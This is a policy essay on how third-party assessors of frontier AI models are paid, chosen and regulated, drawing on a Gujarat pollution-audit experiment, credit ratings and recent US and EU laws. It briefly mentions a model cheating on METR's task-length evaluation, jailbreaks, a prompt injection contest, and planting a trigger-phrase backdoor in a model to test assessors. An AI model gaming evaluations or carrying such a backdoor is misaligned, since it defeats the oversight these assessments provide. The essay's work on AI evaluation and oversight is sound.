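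Individual assessors' finances, career hopes and friendships can affect their independence. Some used to work at AI companies and still own shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

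### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The state required auditors to renew their certification every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and could decertify them for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while doing one properly cost roughly $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

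Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly placed 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied the fee to how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got about $700 per audit, and the most accurate half got about $1,050.

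The team also back-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The table compares the two systems near the end of the second year. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
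|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported readings as within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new system than under the old one. The new system therefore changed how auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. Comparing these firms' readings with the back-checks showed an improvement of similar size, but with less certainty (p = 0.12).

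About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe action for extreme violations, so plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's power made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but fewer than 10% when it was below 1.5 times the limit.

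The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and her co-authors had evidence that the extreme readings were real. They estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive".

The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every auditor under the new rules. The parts also support one another. Even with fees paid from a central pool, auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose them. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing them.

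### What carries over to AI

A back-check requires a measurement that someone else can repeat. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards refused 66% of high-risk requests, and a second team could have checked this by sending the same requests to the same version of the product. Other AI results depend much more on the assessor's judgment. METR's estimate of the longest task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Two honest teams could disagree by that much, so a gap between their estimates wouldn't show that either had been lenient.

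Back-checks would also miss the kinds of bias most likely to affect AI assessments. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, but there is no sign that AI assessors do this. An AI assessor who wants to be invited back is more likely to soften the wording of a finding, accept a narrow scope or put off an awkward question until the next assessment. Rerunning the tests would produce the same scores and might not reveal any of this.

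Random assignment is also harder with AI assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all certified to do much the same work. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organizations in the world. They specialize, so only two or three might be eligible for a biology assessment. An AI assessor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. For complex work, Duflo's team suggests assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

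Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. In September 2026 NPR reported that no law yet required developers to get outside evaluations. Better incentives might make AI assessments more accurate, but they might not make models safer unless customers, insurers or governments act on the reports.

The experiment is still strong evidence against relying on professional rules alone, because Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification for false reports. It doesn't measure how biased AI assessments are now. To measure that, researchers would need to compare assessors chosen by developers with assessors chosen by someone else, giving both groups the same models and the same access.

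### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies are more like AI assessors in some ways, because there are few of them and much of their work depends on judgment. A rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told Jefferson Public Radio that before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

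Duflo and colleagues summarize two studies of how this affected ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are investments built from pools of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

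Neither study was an experiment, and the two agencies may have used different methods. But different methods alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake, unless the methods differed most for the biggest customers.

A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies required clients to pay up front, so an agency would keep its fee even if the client disliked the rating. OpenAI's promise that an assessor's pay never depends on the result gives similar protection. In both cases, however, the client can still choose someone else next time, which is how the firm in the opening example loses its $750,000.

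### Who finances AI assessors

Most of the small groups that assess frontier models are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR depends on donations. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from donors brought together by TED, the conference organization. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies apart from free credits, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

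For-profit assessors such as Gray Swan and Irregular sell tests to developers, so they could lose customers by reporting unwelcome results. But a firm with many clients can upset one and stay in business, while a nonprofit that studies only the most advanced models needs the goodwill of perhaps five companies.

Donations can also create dependence. METR argues that a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, relies more on one source. It received $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That brings the funder's grants to Epoch AI since April 2025 to about $34.6 million. A funder that gives this much can shape what an organization studies, even if it never comments on a result.

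Donors may also want different findings from those developers want. Those who give because they fear catastrophe may be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming report than after an unalarming one. METR has published reassuring conclusions, including that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, which is evidence against it simply being biased toward alarm. Some donors may own shares in AI companies, so assessors should ask their largest donors about this and publish the answers.

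Depending on donors seems less dangerous than depending on the assessed company, because a donor can't lock an assessor out of the model. But Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and small to support the whole field. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that assessors need a viable business model.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

Several evaluation organizations have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. According to NPR, the standard sets what the group calls "minimum operating conditions" and lists questions about how evaluators conducted an evaluation and what conflicts of interest they had. An assessor can answer these questions publicly even if the developer controls other parts of the report.

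SecureBio disclosed that it had only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, while AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers could give less weight to the fact that the assessment didn't find a particular problem. But the standard didn't get SecureBio more time. SecureBio's only alternative was to turn down the work, which would have left the public with less information.

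More than 200 researchers and evaluators asked for stronger conditions in a public letter the same month. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and be protected from retaliation. They also want each developer to admit several groups and give all of them the same access its own safety employees have.

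Editorial control soon became a point of dispute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

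Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models operate. New firms may well make more mistakes, but they also have the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic. Anthropic could deal with the mistakes by sending corrections and publishing a reply if the firm rejected them.

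### Remedies and their costs

The proposed remedies relieve different pressures, so a developer or government would need to combine several of them.

| Remedy | Pressure it relieves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Fear of losing the developer's fee | Someone has to run the fund and stop contributors from steering it |
| Assignment by a third party | Competition to be the most lenient | A poorer match of skills, and less say for the developer over who sees its secrets |
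| Several assessors with equal access | Reliance on one assessor's candor | More staff time, more people who could leak |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a long-term client, hope of a job there | Lost knowledge and a smaller pool of experts |
| Published conflicts | Readers' ignorance of the assessor's interests | Little money, but some loss of privacy for staff |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI to a shared fund. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would be $10 million to $50 million per company. Two contributions of $50 million would exceed the $71 million that METR raised in six months. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Siegel-Singh proposes that governments contribute too, and Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled funding.

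If contributions were voluntary, the companies could still punish the fund by leaving it together. Multi-year commitments would reduce that risk, and a compulsory levy would remove most of it. The fund would also need developers to promise access, since a developer that can't stop an assessor's pay could still refuse to let the assessor in. Independent reviewers, like those in the 2024 safe harbor proposal, could rule on a developer's security objections to an assessor the fund had chosen.

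Using several assessors helps most when they don't all have the same reason to withhold findings. Suppose each has a 40% chance of leaving out an embarrassing finding. If they decide independently, the chance that three assessors all leave it out is about 6%. If all three depend on the same developer for their next job, the chance could stay close to 40%. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would prevent evaluators from working at another company while embedded at one. This would make leaks to rivals less likely but would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

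Koivula and Tlaie also recommend rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Gujarat had such a rule, and its auditors still filed false reports, presumably because a reputation for leniency helped them find the next client. Rotation would therefore do little for independence unless someone other than the developer chose the replacement.

Cooling-off periods would prevent an assessor from taking a job at a company soon after examining it. This could be a serious drawback in such a small field, because an engineer who might want to work at OpenAI or Anthropic next year could decide against becoming an assessor unless the fund paid her during the wait. Conflicts of interest from owning shares are easier to handle, because an organization can keep anyone who owns stock in a developer off that developer's assessments.

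The back-check is the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A fund could pay a second team to rerun a random fifth of an assessor's tests, chosen after the assessor has finished. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available for a few weeks. The fund should be slower to copy the accuracy bonus. Pollution auditors and back-checkers used the same standard procedures, but AI assessors are still working out how to measure many of the risks they study. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to avoid new methods, including ones that might find problems others had missed.

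## Public funding and legal demand for assurance methods

A shared fund could pay assessors without making them depend on one developer, but the assessors would still need good tests, and the market supplies too few. Suppose a biologist could build a test that reliably shows whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus. The test would cost $400,000 to build and would be worth $100,000 to each of five developers, or $500,000 in total. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose $300,000, so each would rather wait for another to pay and then use the published test for free.

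The biologist could keep the test secret and charge developers for running it. Secrecy would also stop developers from training their models on her questions. But buyers would struggle to tell her work from a careless competitor's. Suppose a good assessment costs $200,000 and is worth $250,000 to the buyer, while a careless one costs $40,000 and is worth $50,000. If half the assessments on sale are careless and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $150,000. The biologist can't cover her costs at that price, so she leaves the market and her careless competitors remain.

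Demand for AI assurance is growing, but questions remain about what good assurance should look like, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW. Governments can pay for tests that everyone may use, certify the people who run them, or require developers to hire an assessor. Requiring developers to hire an assessor gives assessors customers, but it doesn't pay for their tests to be developed or prove that the tests are good.

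### Grants, prizes and contracts

The way a funder pays for a new method determines who loses money if the method fails. Suppose a method costs $200,000 to try and has a 20% chance of working. If the funder gives a grant, it pays the $200,000 and has an 80% chance of getting nothing. If it offers a prize, the researcher pays for the attempt, so the prize must be at least $1 million for a lone researcher to break even on average. If two equally good teams compete for a $1 million prize, each would win $180,000 on average, less than the cost of trying.

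On these figures, grants and prizes both cost the funder $1 million per success, but a small university group may be unable to risk $200,000 of its own money competing for a prize. Prizes also need a definition of success that a judge can apply. This is easy to write for a jailbreak that has to make a model answer ten set questions, but harder for a new test of whether a model is deceptive, because experts may disagree about whether the test works.

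Under a procurement contract, a government orders a specified piece of work. The supplier pays for delays and mistakes if the price is fixed, and taxpayers pay for them if the government reimburses costs. Contracts are well suited to running established tests, because both sides can describe the work in advance.

### What governments and companies have funded

The British government has tried to address both the shortage of methods and the uncertainty about quality. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* acknowledges that assurance firms face numerous barriers and promises a fund for new assurance methods, a framework for the skills assessors need, and a consortium to work toward a recognized profession. According to the government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*, the work would include a code of ethics, a description of the access assessors need, and possibly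 a full certification scheme.

Certification would help the biologist if it distinguished her from her careless competitor. A course certificate might not do that, because the competitor could also pass the course and still test carelessly.

The government announced the fund in September 2025 with a budget of £11 million, according to the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. In *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, Horton (2026) called the centre a central pillar of the fund but didn't say whether the £10.5 million came out of the £11 million. A national laboratory is a sensible place to develop measurements that nobody can profitably sell, but if the money did come out of the fund, the remaining £500,000 would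 pay for very few outside projects.

In October 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute opened a grant program with £4 million for the first round and up to £200,000 per project. The grants were for making society more resilient to AI rather than for testing models. The following month, the institute offered bounties for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for software that lets a model act as an agent during a test.

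Developers have also pooled some money. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund. The four companies and several philanthropists contributed more than $10 million, mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques. Sharing the cost is an obvious way to address the biologist's first problem, though developers outside the group can still use the results for free. The sum is also small, about what Koivula and Tlaie's proposed levy would raise from a single company at the low end of their range.

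The US government first endorsed an evaluator in February 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, signed an agreement with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations. They planned to develop tests together, and developers could volunteer to have Scale test their models and share the results with government institutes. Four months later Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. The deal meant that any other developer using Scale would be showing its model to a company nearly half owned by a competitor. CAISI has since worked with Gray Swan on the 2025 prompt injection contest.

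Budgets like these can't show whether the money produced useful tests. To find out, a funder would have to check a year or two later whether developers or government institutes still ran the tests and whether the tests had caught anything that older ones missed. The funder should also count failed projects, because a grant program in which every project succeeds has probably avoided the difficult ones.

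### Who has to hire an assessor

Laws and voluntary codes can create paying customers for assessors. The table compares the main texts. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US House of Representatives, and the others are in force or due to take effect.

| Text | Does a developer have to hire an assessor? | Who may assess | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it signed the safety chapter, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | The model's risks |
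| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large developer | An independent third party with expertise in AI safety | Compliance with the law, and the controls meant to ensure it |
| California SB 813 | No | Auditors that the state designates | Risks, using methods that the auditor proposes |
| California AB 1405 | No | From 2029, only registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law |
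| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Yes, if it is a large developer | A competent third party with no financial ties to it | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment | Yes, if it is a very large developer | An organization with a federal license | Whether the developer's safeguards are adequate |

Developers that sign the EU code's safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable given the shortage of evaluators. But a developer could also fail to find anyone because it offered low pay or short deadlines, so regulators should check the terms it offered.

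Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Signing is voluntary, and nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter more to companies that want government contracts.

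#### California

California has regulated auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on September 9, 2026, including SB 813. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes SB 813 as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. According to the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 1, 2028. Applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency considers their expertise and independence. Verification organizations may take payment from the developer they assess, but not on terms that depend on the result.

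Earlier versions of the bill would have gone further, and one had separate "minimum compliance" and "advanced safety" standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. The enacted law requires the agency to convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. This avoids writing a bad standard into law, but the biologist still can't tell what her test has to achieve.

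AB 1405 sets up a public register of auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the term covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an outside check of whether they do would probably count as a covered audit. The biologist's virus test probably wouldn't, because it measures what a model can do.

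Registered auditors can't check their own work, seek a job with the developer during an audit, or assign someone who worked on the same subject for that developer in the past 12 months. They must describe what they couldn't examine and any gaps in their access, but the report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Accountants count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter this market than for small AI nonprofits.

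The registration fee could also deter small assessors. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). If 50 auditors shared that cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The enacted law only caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, so the state could charge less and cover the difference from its general budget, as it should at least for nonprofits.

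#### Illinois and the federal bill

Illinois will require audits of large AI developers under SB 315. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Accountants have such standards for financial records, but AI assessors have little more than voluntary documents such as AEF-1, so early auditors will have to decide for themselves what much of that phrase means. Developers must publish the results, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*, so outsiders will be able to compare how different auditors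 interpreted the requirement.

The FRONTIER Act would create a national system. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a large developer as one that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and a very large developer as one that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

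Very large developers would have to hire a licensed organization to assess them continuously and report at least every six months. The assessor would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before the government saw the report. The developer would have 14 days to tell the assessor how it planned to fix any weaknesses, and the assessor would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who thought the developer had removed too much could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions.

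The department could revoke the license of an assessor that lost its independence from the AI industry. Scale would probably have lost such a license when Meta bought a stake in the company, but Scale's 2025 agreement with the government was only voluntary.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that impose new audit duties on developers in this area, so it would probably override the Illinois requirement. Its effect on California's register is less clear, because that law regulates auditors rather than developers. If Congress passed the bill but underfunded the licensing office, the country could have fewer working audits than if Illinois had gone ahead alone.

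### Legal protection for developers and assessors

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a legal incentive to get certified. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Plaintiffs already have to show carelessness in a negligence case, and they would also have had to overcome that presumption.

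The enacted law drops the presumption. The fact that an audit took place is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A court can consider a clean audit and still find the developer careless. The change protects victims from weak certificates. It also removes a major reason for a California developer to hire a designated assessor, especially since an audit that lists unrepaired weaknesses could help the plaintiff.

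Illinois can enforce its law through civil penalties, but the law gives individuals no new right to sue. A person harmed by an AI system would therefore have to sue under other law, such as negligence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the assessor's willful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. A company that lost $2 billion in property therefore couldn't sue the assessor, even for a deliberately false report. This immunity makes sense for small organizations that no insurer would cover against a disaster. But the exception should also include deliberate falsehoods that cause financial loss, because honest assessors would still be protected.

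The immunity wouldn't cover accidents like the break-ins of 2026. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and an agent that copies a few hundred rows of a company's data causes far less harm than that.

### Do mandates produce better assessments?

Supporters of mandatory assessment expect it to attract talent. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the FRONTIER Act would draw former AI company engineers and insurance veterans into new firms, which would compete on their track records. The foundation traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments set goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, also expects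 a competitive marketplace. Fathom has a stake in the idea, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the group as the bill's source.

Critics reply that it is too early to require or regulate audits that nobody yet knows how to do well. In July 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because objective standards were lacking, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written hearing summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The legislature partly accepted the point. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

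The texts of these laws can't settle the argument, and no Illinois audit can be due before 2028. Gujarat's pollution audits are better evidence. That mandate did create a market, but many auditors reported false readings until someone other than the audited plants assigned, paid and checked them. Gujarat's auditors also had an advantage over AI assessors, because methods for measuring smoke were already well established.

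Whether the lack of established methods matters depends on what the law requires an assessor to find out. An Illinois auditor can already do the useful work of reading records and talking to staff to check whether a developer ran the tests it committed to in its framework. But the developer writes that framework, and if it commits only to a basic virus test, it can comply by running that test and has no reason to buy the biologist's better one. Critics are right to expect minimal compliance in such cases.

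The federal bill's continuing assessments would be much harder to carry out. A developer's safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster were 1%, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. At 3%, the expected loss would be $30 billion and it would fail. No existing test can distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3% chance. METR couldn't even robustly estimate the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, which is much simpler to measure.

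Competition wouldn't reliably reveal which assessors were good either, because disasters are rare. Suppose each developer under a lax assessor has a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and a careful assessor cuts that to 0.5%. After assessing ten developers for a year, the lax assessor would have about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the careful one about 95%. A buyer could hardly tell them apart, and the lax assessor would probably charge less.

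The FRONTIER Act addresses some of this. Assessors applying for a license would have to explain how they will keep their methods up to date, which would give them a reason to invest in new tests. The Commerce Department could order extra assessments to reproduce an assessor's findings, like the back-checks in Gujarat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many licensed assessors exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

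Even a well-designed audit mandate would not adequately fund the development of new assurance methods. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year for audits, assessors would share $10 million and spend most of it on staff time. If one assessor spent $400,000 of its share on a new virus test, its rivals would copy the test once it was published. Governments that require audits therefore also need to fund the development of methods. They should start by requiring checks that assessors can already do, such as whether a developer followed its own rules, and add harder ones as tests improve.

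Licensing bodies could also measure assessors' skill without waiting for a disaster. An agency could give each applicant a model trained to answer dangerous questions only when a certain phrase appears, along with company records in which staff had ignored several alerts. Developers and regulators would learn much more about quality from the share of planted faults each applicant found than from a list of qualifications. The biologist could also use her result to prove that her test is worth its price. The agency would need to change the faults for every round, and a firm that found them all could still miss a kind of fault that nobody had thought to plant.
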